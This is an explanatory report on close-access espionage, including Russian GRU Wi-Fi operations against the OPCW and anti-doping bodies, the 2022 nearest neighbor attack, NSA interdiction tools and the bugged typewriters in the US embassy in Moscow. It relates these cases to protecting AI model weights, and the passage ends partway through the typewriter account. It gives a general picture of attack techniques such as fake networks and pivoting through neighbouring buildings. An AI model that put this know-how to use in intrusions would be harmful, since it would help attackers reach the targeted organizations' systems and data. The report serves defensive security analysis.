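# Close-access spying and hardware implants, and what they imply for AI data centers and offices

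## What close-access operations are and why states run them

A close-access operation is an intelligence operation that needs people or equipment physically near the target or inside it. Most state hacking is instead done remotely over the internet, using a stolen password, a malicious email or a software flaw. In a close-access operation, a team might park outside a building and attack its Wi-Fi, or an agency might open a crate of routers on its way to the buyer. An intruder might leave a device in an office, or a new intern might secretly work for a foreign service.

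Embassies, government agencies and international organizations make up most of the known victims. Companies that build advanced AI now have reason to study the subject too, because they hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, compares the cost of training a model with what a thief would need to run a stolen copy. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who copies the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights.

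There is no agreed distance that counts as "close." *Proximity operations in cyberspace* (2024), an article on the Spanish security blog Security Art Work, provisionally defines it as the distance at which the target can detect or neutralize the attacker. That distance is usually measured in meters, though a drone can extend it to kilometers. The definition makes sense because this danger is what separates an attacker in a parking lot from a hacker on another continent.

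American agencies have used the term "close access" in both a narrow and a wide sense. In a secret 2009 estimate, they listed it separately from insider access, remote access and supply-chain operations, according to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, an account of leaked documents about tampering with equipment. But by 2012, a close-access program at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, also included supply-chain tampering and hardware implants, as The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) showed. The wide sense is more useful because every form except remote access puts a person or an object within the victim's reach.

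### The four forms

A team working from nearby stays outside the target's premises but has to find a spot where the target's signals are still strong enough to catch. These may be Wi-Fi traffic, voices behind a window, or compromising emanations, which are unintended electrical, radio, sound or light signals that reveal what a machine is processing. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), on the intelligence blog Electrospaces, puts a microphone at the simple end of the range and the capture of emanations at the sophisticated end. Pure listening leaves no trace on the victim's machines. Breaking into a Wi-Fi network does leave connections and log-ins in its records, but they expose the intrusion only if someone keeps and reads those records. The team also carries evidence in its phones, rental papers and equipment.

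An attacker who alters equipment before delivery doesn't have to go to the building, but needs access to a parcel, a factory or a supplier. In interdiction, an agency diverts a shipment, adds an implant to the equipment and sends it on to the buyer. An implant is hardware or software that a spy hides in a device to collect data, send it out or give control of the device. In June 2010 the head of an NSA department described how staff did this and resealed the packages to hide the change. According to ITPro's *NSA intercepted international shipments of computer hardware*, one such implant connected back to the agency only after several months.

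A spy service can also supply the equipment itself. According to an entry The Intercept found in a leaked US intelligence wiki, France's foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax equipment to Senegal's security services from 2002 and by 2004 could access everything those systems processed. The information came from a source with only indirect access. Such an operation leaves evidence in the device, which may stay with the victim for years, and in any signals it sends home. That evidence can be hard to find, and code in a computer's firmware, the first software to run when the machine starts, survives erasing the hard drive and reinstalling the operating system.

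Entering the premises means getting past doors, guards and cameras to a particular desk, cable or machine. Spies can also physically access devices in other locations, which RAND counts as a separate method. A laptop in a hotel room is easier to reach than a server behind a guarded door. An entry may leave door records, camera footage or a damaged lock, and a later search could find any device the intruder planted. An intruder who only copies or photographs material may leave no trace.

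An intelligence service can avoid having to break in by recruiting someone who already has access, through money, threats or persuasion, or by getting its own officer hired. In April 2022 the Netherlands turned back a man who was due to start an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague under a Brazilian name. AIVD (2022), the Dutch domestic intelligence service, identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. AIVD estimates that a cover identity like his generally takes years to build. The internship would have given him access to the court's building and systems, and a chance to recruit others there. An insider's log-ins and door swipes look like ordinary work, so evidence of spying tends to be in the person's background, contacts and finances.

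Real operations combine these forms. A bribed technician can carry in an implant, and a team outside can collect what it transmits. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes typical attacks as chains of several methods, used in sequence or in parallel. Closing one route therefore protects a defender less than it may seem to.

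### Why a service accepts the risk

Remote hacking costs less and exposes nobody to arrest, so a service needs a reason to send people out.

One reason is that some systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. Somebody has to carry the attack in or build it in beforehand. The Intercept reported that a 2012 page of the US intelligence wiki put supply-chain attacks first among the threats to air-gapped computers. The 2009 estimate predicted that rivals would turn to these "resource-intensive tactics" to get around the extra security on classified American networks. If that was right, better defenses against remote hacking push the most determined attackers toward entering buildings and tampering with deliveries.

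States often turn to close access after a remote attempt has failed. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, which announced an indictment in October 2018, alleges that GRU officers in Russia first sent deceptive emails to steal log-in details. When that produced no log-ins, or only accounts without the right privileges, a team traveled to where the victims were and attacked the Wi-Fi they used, including in hotels. Once in, the team passed its access to colleagues in Russia, who continued the operation remotely. The close-access part of such an operation may last only a few days, and its purpose is to make remote hacking possible.

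Other secrets never cross a network in usable form. A conversation in an ambassador's office is just sound in a room. An encrypted message is readable on the machine where it was typed, but not in transit, and the key that decrypts it may never leave the device that stores it. Christopher Soghoian, then principal technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that the spread of encryption had made stealing keys irresistible to intelligence agencies.

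The weights of a leading AI model fill terabytes, so a thief needs a channel that can carry that much data. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many of the valuable techniques behind such a model fit into a brief conversation, a short written description or a glance at a screen. A microphone may therefore be enough to steal a training method, even though it is no use for stealing weights.

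These gains come with a risk of getting caught, and the consequences vary by country. In 2018, the Dutch caught four GRU officers outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The officers held diplomatic passports, and the Dutch put them on a plane home the same day. They had been careless with their equipment and papers. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* interprets this carelessness as a sign that the GRU did not think such work very risky, least of all in the Netherlands. In a hostile country, officers would take more care to carry nothing that could identify them. The paper's interpretation is a guess about motive, but the mild outcome gives it some support.

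### Who does the work

Close-access operations require skill both in getting people and equipment into place and in making technical sense of what they collect, which intelligence services usually keep apart. The United States combined the two in the Special Collection Service (SCS), which the NSA and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) run together, mainly from American embassies. NSA's *The State of Covert Collection* (2006), a leaked internal newsletter interview with the SCS's director and deputy director, recounts its history. For years the Army, the Air Force and the CIA had each run covert listening posts abroad, and one embassy might house two of them at opposite ends of the building. Congress objected to the duplication and told the NSA and the CIA to merge the programs. The SCS began work in 1979 with more than forty sites.

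The number of sites peaked at 88 in 1988 and was 82 in 2006, according to the second day's installment of the NSA interview. Twelve of those 82 had opened since September 11, 2001. By then the embassy posts were used not only to intercept radio signals but also to support the NSA's hackers and to watch hostile intelligence services that were trying to track CIA officers.

*The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* says that in these joint CIA-NSA units, CIA officers get the physical or human access and NSA specialists handle the interception equipment. The units' leaders, however, called their operations "completely unified" and claimed that nobody could tell the two agencies' people apart. The director and deputy come from different agencies, and the deputy becomes director every two years. Still, the CIA was slower than the NSA to share results with allies because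 it had people at risk, whereas the NSA stood to lose technology or code-breaking methods.

The NSA also has its own field operatives, in a program called TAREX (Target Exploitation). It directs and funds their work, shares authority over them with the Army's intelligence command, and places them in operations run by the CIA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Defense Intelligence Agency. In 2012 TAREX had forward posts in South Korea, Germany and Beijing. The Intercept noted that all three countries have large makers of telecommunications equipment, but the leaked guide does not describe what the staff there did. A 2004 briefing paper also mentions NSA personnel "under cover" in connection with commercial companies. It is unknown whether they worked at the companies or only visited, and whether the companies were American or foreign.

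The Russian team of 2018 had much the same mix on a small scale. Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov were the hackers, and Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin provided human-intelligence support. All four flew in, which suggests that the GRU kept no such unit at its embassy in The Hague. A resident post can listen for years under diplomatic protection, while a traveling team can follow a target to a conference hotel but has to bring its equipment through an airport and leaves a trail of bookings.

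RAND's scale of operational capacity ranks attackers from OC1 to OC5. An OC1 operation has roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. An OC5 operation has roughly a thousand leading experts, years to spend, up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. The matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade a site by the attackers it can probably stop, so an SL5 site could plausibly claim to thwart most OC5 operations. In the definitions, as reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both OC4 and OC5 include people experienced in physical operations and in gathering human intelligence. An OC4 operation takes about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred of them a year.

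### How the public knows, and what it misses

Public knowledge of close access comes from indictments, leaks, seized equipment and declassified histories, each of which has its own bias. Indictments contain accusations, and the US Department of Justice notes that the GRU officers are presumed innocent until convicted. Declassified histories, such as the NSA's account of the bugged typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow, tend to come out decades later, when the technology is out of date. The leaked NSA papers come mostly from one former contractor, Edward Snowden. They cover American methods in far more detail than Chinese or Russian ones, and they stop in 2013.

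Seized equipment is the best evidence of what a service did, but it becomes available only when an operation fails. The equipment abandoned in The Hague held records of earlier trips to Switzerland and Malaysia, so one failure exposed work that had gone undisturbed. Even then, the public might have learned nothing. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the minister called it a "highly unusual step" to expose the Russian operation and give details of the Dutch one that stopped it. The Dutch went public when they did because American charges due the same day would have revealed the details anyway.

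People disagree about how many attacks are missing from this record. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so counting detected cases understates the threat. Outsiders cannot check that claim. Trammell Hudson, a security researcher who has found firmware flaws himself, was puzzled that so few firmware attacks had come to light. He suggested to The Intercept that either the industry is bad at detecting them or spies save them, along with hardware implants, for very select targets. Both may be true, and neither should much reassure an AI company that expects to be such a target.

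The public record may also include operations that never happened. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro flatly denied it, and American and British cybersecurity officials saw no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its story, but no one has publicly produced one of the chips. Experts RAND consulted largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, where public evidence is thinnest.

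## Russian military intelligence and its targets' Wi-Fi, 2016 to 2022

Russia's GRU sent a close-access team abroad between 2016 and 2018, and no other such team has left a fuller public record. Its two hackers came from Unit 26165, known to security companies as APT28 or Fancy Bear, which does much of its work remotely from Russia. Most public knowledge of the team comes from two documents released on October 4, 2018: the Dutch Ministry of Defence's account of the failed operation in The Hague, and the American indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets*, from the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania.

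The two documents' accounts of The Hague match closely, but this is weak corroboration because Dutch prosecutors had given the Americans information from Dutch military intelligence. For the earlier trips, the indictment also draws on the victims' computer records.

### The Hague, April 10 to 13, 2018

In April 2018 the OPCW, which implements the treaty banning chemical weapons, was working on two cases in which Russia had a stake. According to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*, it was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in Salisbury. It was also due to analyze the April 7 chemical attack in Douma, Syria.

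The four men flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on Tuesday, April 10. Aleksei Morenets took a taxi to the airport from a street behind his unit's barracks and kept the receipt. His passport number and that of his fellow hacker, Evgenii Serebriakov, differed by one digit. A Russian embassy employee met the team and took them through customs. They checked into a hotel next to the OPCW.

On Wednesday the two support officers, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin, rented a Citroën C3 until the following Monday and hid the hacking equipment in its trunk. Dutch military intelligence noticed the team that same day. The Dutch Ministry of Defence credits the discovery to routine counterintelligence work and information from an unnamed partner service. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* repeats another possible explanation, later reported by the Dutch newspaper NRC. A man at the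 embassy who was involved in the operation kept telephoning Moscow, and someone may have been listening.

By the end of Thursday, the Dutch had worked out that the target was the OPCW. Pictures on Minin's camera confirmed it. The team had meanwhile checked into a second hotel, also next to the OPCW building.

On Friday, April 13, the men left the car in the parking lot of the Marriott Hotel, which borders the OPCW's grounds, with the trunk facing the headquarters. An antenna inside lay under a jacket and pointed the same way. According to the indictment, the equipment could intercept Wi-Fi signals over a long distance and collect users' login details. The team could control it from an attached laptop or over a 4G connection, so nobody had to stay in the car.

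The equipment was running when the Dutch stepped in at 4:45 that afternoon. The men tried to disable it, and Morenets tried to destroy a smartphone. Dutch officers escorted the four out of the country the same day, without their equipment. Some later accounts, including one in the Kyiv Post, wrongly say that the Dutch arrested them.

The Dutch acted at once, which kept the team out of the OPCW's network but gave up the chance to watch what it would do there. The head of Dutch military intelligence, General Onno Eichelsheim, said the equipment did not show why the GRU had targeted the organization. The motive is therefore an inference from the OPCW's caseload that month.

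Phone logs showed that some of the seized phones were first used on April 9, through the mobile phone mast nearest the unit's barracks in Moscow. The men carried $20,000 and €20,000. They also had train tickets to Bern for April 17, and Serebriakov had looked up a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that analyzes chemical weapons for the OPCW. His laptop held a list of the Wi-Fi networks it had joined, including one at a hotel in Lausanne in September 2016 and one in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017.

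Russia denied that any of this was spying. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said "there was nothing secret" about the trip, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia dismisses suspected spy hacking as routine trip to The Hague*. The foreign ministry said the four were specialists who tested the computer security of Russian diplomatic missions. They did carry printed pictures of the missions in Geneva and Bern, but testing a Russian embassy's security doesn't require aiming an antenna at the OPCW from a hotel parking lot.

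### How a Wi-Fi connection gives up a password

Wi-Fi uses radio signals that travel beyond a building's walls, so anyone within range can receive them. Encryption normally hides what the signals carry, so attackers often target the moment when a device connects.

A phone or laptop recognizes a familiar network largely by its name, which anyone can copy. If an attacker nearby broadcasts the same name with a strong signal, the device may join the false network. This puts the attacker between the victim and the internet, a position known as "man-in-the-middle." The attacker can then present a fake login page, read anything the victim sends without further encryption, or redirect the browser to a server that infects the device.

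An attacker can instead break into the real network. A hotel's router handles every guest's traffic, so an intruder who controls it doesn't have to trick anyone into joining a false network. Even an ordinary connection to the hotel's Wi-Fi may let an attacker reach other guests' laptops directly.

Several ordinary protections make this harder. Most websites encrypt their traffic separately from the Wi-Fi network, which hides passwords even from someone who controls the router. An office network can use a digital certificate to identify itself to devices, and a certificate is much harder to copy than a network name. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in.

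Serebriakov's backpack contained a Wi-Fi Pineapple, a device that can imitate a legitimate network. It costs about $100 and is popular with both criminals and professional security testers. The equipment in the car was far more capable. Eichelsheim said his service had not previously known of the technique the team planned to use to infect the OPCW's network, but he didn't explain it further.

*The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* compares the equipment in the car with the NSA's tools. The nearest equivalent seems to be BLINDDATE, software that runs on a mobile antenna system, which the NSA could also attach to a drone. An NSA picture shows it in Afghanistan. One of its components, BADDECISION, uses the man-in-the-middle position to redirect a target's web traffic to an NSA FOXACID server, which then infects the computer. According to a 2010 NSA presentation, this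 seems to work even on networks with WPA or WPA2, the standard forms of Wi-Fi encryption at the time.

NIGHTSTAND, another NSA tool, attacks a target by injecting data into its Wi-Fi traffic. In *NIGHTSTAND*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2014) presumed that the tool could also send users to FOXACID servers. The NSA claimed successful attacks from up to eight miles away. A guard would have almost no chance of noticing an attacker at that distance, whereas the Russians had parked next door. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that the tool ran on a version of Linux from 2004, so someone who knew how to break into that system might be able to hack the attacker in return.

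This evidence shows that a rich intelligence service had ways around ordinary Wi-Fi encryption at least eight years before the Hague operation, but it doesn't identify the GRU's method. If anything about that method was new, it was probably only the details.

### Rio de Janeiro, July to September 2016

The team's earlier trips had gone much better. In 2016 its targets were the organizations that police doping in sport. On July 18 an investigator for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) published a report on how the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics. The findings led to the exclusion of 111 Russian athletes from the Summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro and of all Russian athletes from the Paralympics. Scans of WADA's network for weak points began the day the report came out.

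Morenets was in Rio when the report came out, on a trip from July 10 to 19. He returned with Serebriakov from August 13 to 19, during the Games. According to the indictment, a colleague, Ivan Yermakov, supported them remotely. On August 13 and 14, Yermakov looked up a hotel chain where Olympic and anti-doping officials were staying. Within minutes he was researching the Wi-Fi routers in some of its hotels and ways to break into them, including guessing passwords by brute force.

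About 15 hours before the two men left, an anti-doping official of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) logged in from Brazil to ADAMS, WADA's database of drug tests, athletes' whereabouts and medical exemptions. The GRU captured the official's username and password. It used these and a second login that the official had for the Rio Games to view the data available to those two accounts, but it could not reach the rest of the database.

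The hackers exported large amounts of data on August 29 and September 6. On September 12, athletes' medical records began to appear on a website in the name of the "Fancy Bears' Hack Team." The site eventually published records of nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries. Many of the WADA documents on it differed from the originals.

The indictment doesn't explain exactly how the GRU captured the password. The team was in Rio to attack officials' Wi-Fi, and the official logged in there during the team's visit, so the GRU probably captured the password over Wi-Fi. The evidence for a Wi-Fi attack is weaker in the case of the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA), another victim that summer. One of its senior officials used hotel Wi-Fi and other networks in Rio for work, and on September 6 the GRU obtained the official's login details for USADA's email and its virtual private network (VPN), which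 gives staff remote access. The official's mailbox held more than 90,000 messages.

But Morenets and Serebriakov had gone home on August 19, and the American official didn't arrive until late August. If Wi-Fi was the route, the team must have left behind a way in that colleagues could use from Russia. This is possible, since the indictment describes the trips as efforts to break into the networks and keep "persistent access" to them. The hackers could also have got in with an ordinary deceptive email. Over the following week, they tried the official's login on 33 USADA systems and failed each time.

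### Lausanne, September 2016

A month after Rio, WADA held a conference at a hotel in Lausanne, Switzerland. Serebriakov checked into the same hotel on September 18, and Morenets into one nearby where anti-doping officials were also staying. Both had booked four nights.

One guest, a senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (CCES), Canada's anti-doping agency, was using a laptop on the hotel's Wi-Fi. The indictment alleges that on September 19 the GRU broke into that network and used it to reach the laptop. The hackers read the official's email and installed, or tried to install, several kinds of malware on the laptop. The same day, the CCES issued a statement condemning the theft of athletes' records from WADA.

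The UK government is slightly more cautious about the method, saying that someone on the same hotel network "probably" deployed the malicious software. Serebriakov's laptop had connected to Wi-Fi at the hotel that month, which strengthens the case. The indictment dates the break-in to September 19 in one place and September 20 to 22 in another, but this small discrepancy doesn't affect the main point.

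The official nearly caught the hackers on September 20, when he or she happened to look in the laptop's sent folder and found an email to the chief medical officer of another sports body that the official had never written. The email was full of typing errors and contained what looked like a malicious link. It ended with "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen" instead of the official's usual phone signature.

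That same day the hackers began using the official's login details to move from the laptop into the CCES's network in Ottawa. They installed more software there, including a tool for extracting scrambled passwords, and stayed until at least October 24, when the CCES took its network offline. By then they had been in the network for almost five weeks after the official found the strange email. The indictment does not say whether the official reported the email. In December, the Fancy Bears website published CCES emails and data.

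The two men's few days in a Swiss hotel led to a long intrusion into an office in Ottawa. Securing the office's Wi-Fi would not have prevented it, because they got in through a laptop that an employee had taken on a trip.

Less is known about the trip to Malaysia in December 2017. Serebriakov's laptop joined a network in a district of Kuala Lumpur where many of the government bodies then investigating the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine are based. The UK government says the GRU's operation in Malaysia targeted institutions including the attorney general's office and the police. Neither the British nor the Dutch said whether the operation succeeded.

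### When remote hacking was not enough

According to paragraphs 8 and 26 of the indictment, the GRU sent people when remote hacking had failed or the accounts it had broken into did not give enough access. These reasons explain some of the trips better than others.

The second visit to Rio fits this well. On August 4 the GRU emailed eleven WADA employees, posing as the agency's chief technology officer. About four clicked the link, and the hackers used the stolen login details to enter their WADA accounts. But they got the athletes' records through the IOC official's login two weeks later.

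The operation in The Hague fits this pattern too. PoliticsHome reported that the GRU was understood to have first tried to hack the OPCW's systems from Moscow, and to have sent the team when that failed. After the Dutch expelled the team, the GRU returned to email. According to the UK government, in May 2018 the GRU sent OPCW employees messages that appeared to come from the Swiss federal authorities.

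Other trips fit less well. Morenets first went to Rio eight days before the earliest scan of WADA's network that the indictment mentions, and the indictment mentions no attempt to hack the CCES remotely before the Lausanne trip. The investigators may have missed or left out earlier attempts, but it is also plausible that the GRU sometimes traveled because a good opportunity was coming up. The dates of the Olympics and of an anti-doping conference are public long in advance, and both bring officials from many organizations into a few hotels, where they work on networks their employers don't control.

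### Carelessness or confidence

After the failed operation in The Hague, many people concluded that the GRU was incompetent. The taxi receipt and consecutive passport numbers made the team look foolish, and leaving the list of old Wi-Fi connections on the laptop was a serious mistake because it tied the failed operation to successful ones.

*The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* argues instead that the service saw little risk. The men's behavior gives this some support, because they took precautions where they thought it mattered. The Dutch Ministry of Defence noted their "considerable degree of security awareness." They used many separate phones, tried to evade surveillance, and threw away their hotel room trash elsewhere. Those habits protect against someone following the team or searching its room, but not against someone seizing everything the team is carrying,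 which the men do not seem to have prepared for.

They had some reason not to. At least three earlier trips had passed without public exposure, and they had diplomatic passports and embassy help. States also usually send foreign spies, especially those under diplomatic cover, home rather than put them on trial, partly because they want the same treatment for their own spies.

The more serious damage came six months after the team's expulsion, when the Dutch published the men's names and photographs and the Americans charged them. The GRU may have misjudged that risk, since such detailed exposure was new. American prosecutors did not charge twelve Russian intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party until July 2018, three months after the expulsion.

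Overconfidence and carelessness can go together, and public evidence doesn't settle how much of each there was. But the mistakes are not much comfort to a defender. They helped investigators reconstruct the operations afterward, but the team was stopped because a counterintelligence service spotted it within a day of its arrival. The Dutch account describes no role for the OPCW's own staff or guards. A company in a city with a less watchful service might never have learned that the car was there.

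### The nearest neighbor intrusion, 2022

Four years after the operation in The Hague, the same unit got onto a target's Wi-Fi without sending anyone to the site. *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024), written for the American security company Volexity, describes the case. The target, a Volexity customer referred to as Organization A, had an office in Washington, DC, and worked on projects involving Ukraine. United Nations University's *Russian Hackers Exploit Weak Wi-Fi Security in Novel "Nearest Neighbor" Attack* dates the discovery of the intrusion to February 4, 2022, about three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion.

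The hackers began by password spraying one of Organization A's internet-facing services, trying a few likely passwords on a large number of accounts. They found working passwords for three employees, but couldn't use them to log in over the internet because the organization's internet services also required a second factor. The Wi-Fi didn't require one, so anyone within radio range could join with a working username and password (TechTarget, *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'*, 2024).

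The hackers were thousands of miles away, so they needed a computer within range of Organization A's Wi-Fi. They broke into Organization B, across the street, and searched its network for a machine with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled this machine through the wired connection and used its Wi-Fi adapter to log in to Organization A with one of the stolen passwords. Volexity also found that the hackers had connected by Wi-Fi to both organizations from a third victim nearby, Organization C, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*. The hackers had entered one of the neighbors through a VPN that didn't require a second factor either.

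Inside Organization A, the hackers relied mostly on tools that come with Windows, which makes an intruder look like an ordinary administrator. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalog of hacking methods, lists the techniques. The hackers copied the files in which Windows stores passwords, changed the firewall's rules to reach other machines, and compressed the data they wanted before sending it out. They then used a Windows utility to overwrite the files they had deleted, which Volexity had never seen an attacker do.

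The investigation took a month and a half. Volexity could see that someone was connecting over Wi-Fi, and with help from Organization B, the investigators traced the connection to a hijacked laptop. Volexity's founder, Steven Adair, told Wired that the connection came from the building next door rather than a car in the street, in remarks that the Kyiv Post reprinted.

About a month later, the hackers came back through the guest Wi-Fi, which Organization A believed to be completely separate from its internal network. But one system was connected to both. The hackers used an account whose password nobody had reset to cross into the internal network and regain access to the valuable data, according to the passage of Volexity's report that TechTarget quotes. The Kyiv Post instead reports that the defenders quickly detected and blocked this second attempt. Volexity's own words are the better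 evidence, though the defenders may well have caught the hackers soon after they got in.

Identifying the attackers took much longer. Investigators had no physical evidence like the taxi receipt in the earlier case, and the attackers' use of ordinary Windows tools left few clues. The attribution came in April 2024, when Microsoft described GooseEgg, a tool that exploits a flaw in how Windows handles printing. The file names and locations matched those Volexity had found two years earlier. Microsoft said that only this GRU group used the tool, so the attribution depends on Microsoft being right about that.

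MITRE dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024, but the end date probably reflects the publication of Volexity's report that month. The detailed accounts describe events in the first half of 2022.

John Hultquist, of the security company Mandiant, described this as a close-access operation "without the close access." Whether it counts as close access depends on the definition. It involved equipment physically near the target, though the equipment belonged to somebody else. The Spanish definition, which requires the attacker to be within the distance at which the target can detect or neutralize them, would exclude it because nobody in Washington could have physically reached the hackers.

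Using a hijacked laptop across the street, the GRU no longer risked having officers caught near the target, as they were at the Marriott. Unlike four men in a rental car, the laptop could also stay there for months without attracting attention.

However, the method works only if the target's Wi-Fi accepts a password alone and a neighbor within radio range is easy to hack and has a suitable computer. The target can fix the first weakness itself, but a tenant in a city cannot see or control its neighbors' security. Volexity advised protecting Wi-Fi logins as carefully as remote access over a VPN and keeping wired and wireless networks apart, which is equally sound advice for an AI developer's office.

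One intrusion is thin evidence that the GRU changed its policy after its embarrassment in The Hague, though the Kyiv Post presents the case as a response to it. Hultquist thinks the GRU will still send people if a target is important enough and there is no easier way. It is also unclear how common the new method is. Adair told Wired that this was the first such case Volexity had worked on.

### Hired teenagers and hijacked cameras, 2025 and 2026

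Wi-Fi spying returned to The Hague in 2025, this time with much less expert suspects. In September, Dutch police arrested two 17-year-old boys. One had allegedly walked past the offices of Europol and Eurojust and the Canadian embassy in August with a "Wi-Fi sniffer," a device that finds nearby networks and intercepts data. The boy's father said a pro-Russian hacker had recruited his son on the messaging service Telegram, according to DutchNews' *Two Dutch teens arrested for spying, possibly for Russia* (2025).

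Eurojust, which coordinates criminal justice between European countries, would be an obvious target for Russia because it hosts the team investigating alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine (The Moscow Times, *Netherlands Detains 2 Teens on Suspicion of Spying for Pro-Russia Hackers*, 2025). But the link to Russia rests on the father's account and Dutch media reports. Prosecutors declined to confirm it to Infosecurity Magazine (*Dutch Authorities Arrest Teens in Foreign Interference Case*).

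If the allegation is true, the GRU or a similar organization has found a cheaper way to get close to its targets. In *The Cyberespionage Gig Economy*, Uren (2025) notes that Russian services have hired locals across Europe for sabotage and surveillance since at least 2022, but that hiring them for computer espionage is new. He doubts that teenagers could replace trained hackers. They could, however, map the networks around a building, which would help someone planning another nearest neighbor attack. The service also loses very little if a recruit is caught, and the recruit probably knows nothing about its other operations.

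Uren suspects that the same thing is happening in other countries. He thinks the Netherlands has exposed two of these operations more because its counterintelligence is good than because the targets there are valuable. The police unit that made the 2025 arrests was new and had been set up to deal with foreign espionage, according to Hvylya's *Two Dutch Teenagers Allegedly Map Sensitive Sites in The Hague*.

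Russian hackers have also used other people's equipment to watch. In July 2026, Dutch intelligence agencies reported that Russian hackers had broken into internet-connected cameras, including a small number along military routes in the Netherlands, according to NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies* (2026). The cameras gave Russia information about transport routes and military equipment bound for Ukraine, which a generation ago would have required an observer at the roadside.

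## The bugged typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow

Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence hid implants in sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the US consulate in Leningrad, now St. Petersburg. The implants recorded what people typed and sent it out by radio. They stayed in place far longer than the GRU's Wi-Fi teams, who worked from outside a building and left after a few days. The NSA's operation to find the implants was called Project GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy*, by the agency's historian Sharon Maneki (2012), reconstructs it from internal reports and interviews with participants.

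Americans already knew the Soviets bugged their embassy. The most famous example was a microphone in a carved Great Seal that hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952. But the Americans believed the Soviets relied entirely on bugs that picked up speech. The typewriter implants were the first bugs they had found that collected text from an office machine.

### A tip from an ally

In August 1983 the NSA learned that a friendly country had found a Soviet bug in equipment at its embassy. The analysts it sent found a wireless, remotely controlled device that someone without technical training could install quickly. Making its parts took a large, modern industry, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets had built more of the devices. If the KGB, the Soviet security service, put this much effort into spying on an American ally, it would surely do the same to the United States.

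Maneki does not name the ally, but it was probably France. In April 1985 the French magazine Le Point published a message that the French embassy in Moscow had sent to Paris on January 11, 1983. The message reported electronic bugs in all of the embassy's teleprinters, which send and receive typed messages (Dobbs, *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*, Washington Post, 1985). The embassy had installed the six teleprinters in late 1976 and early 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). This fits Maneki's description of the ally's bug, which was not in a typewriter and worked very differently from the bugs in the American typewriters.

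### Eleven tons of equipment

Searching the machines inside the embassy would have risked alerting the Soviets, who had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring foreign technicians investigating bugs. Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at the NSA, planned instead to replace almost everything that plugged into a wall socket and examine the old equipment in the United States. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. Ambassador Arthur Hartman learned of it from a handwritten note that the NSA team delivered on arrival. He told his staff they were getting a communications upgrade.

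Deeley gave his people a hundred days to replace the equipment. The embassy had no central inventory, and its diagrams often didn't match the machines it had. The NSA found replacements for everything except most of the typewriters. The embassy used about 250 Selectrics, but IBM could spare only fifty, which went to the most sensitive offices. Even those were an afterthought, according to NSA's *The Year of the Spy*, a chapter of another declassified history. The official in charge said he would have shipped the rest of the equipment "without a wink" if the typewriters had not arrived in time.

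The new machines could have become the next targets, so NSA technicians X-rayed each one, took it apart and recorded any oddities for comparison when they checked it again after use. They sealed the equipment in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy and fastened the wrapping on the crates with microscopically marked staples. Light sensors in the shipping trailers recorded when anyone opened a door.

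About ten tons of equipment went into the embassy and eleven tons came out. The team carried most of it by hand, because the Soviets turned off the elevator for "preventive maintenance" after the first day of deliveries. The NSA found no sign that anyone had tampered with the shipments in either direction.

### Comparison with a clean machine

About 25 people searched the old equipment at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, starting with the cipher machines. They inspected each item, X-rayed it and compared the image with a known standard for that model. For two months they found nothing. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician named Michael Arneson noticed an extra coil in the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole typewriter and saw a mass of electronics near the keyboard.

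The next morning, engineers argued about whether this was a bug, since some typewriters had a memory, which could explain extra circuits. The location of the circuits persuaded them. They were inside a metal support bar that ran the length of the machine and looked like a single solid piece to the naked eye.

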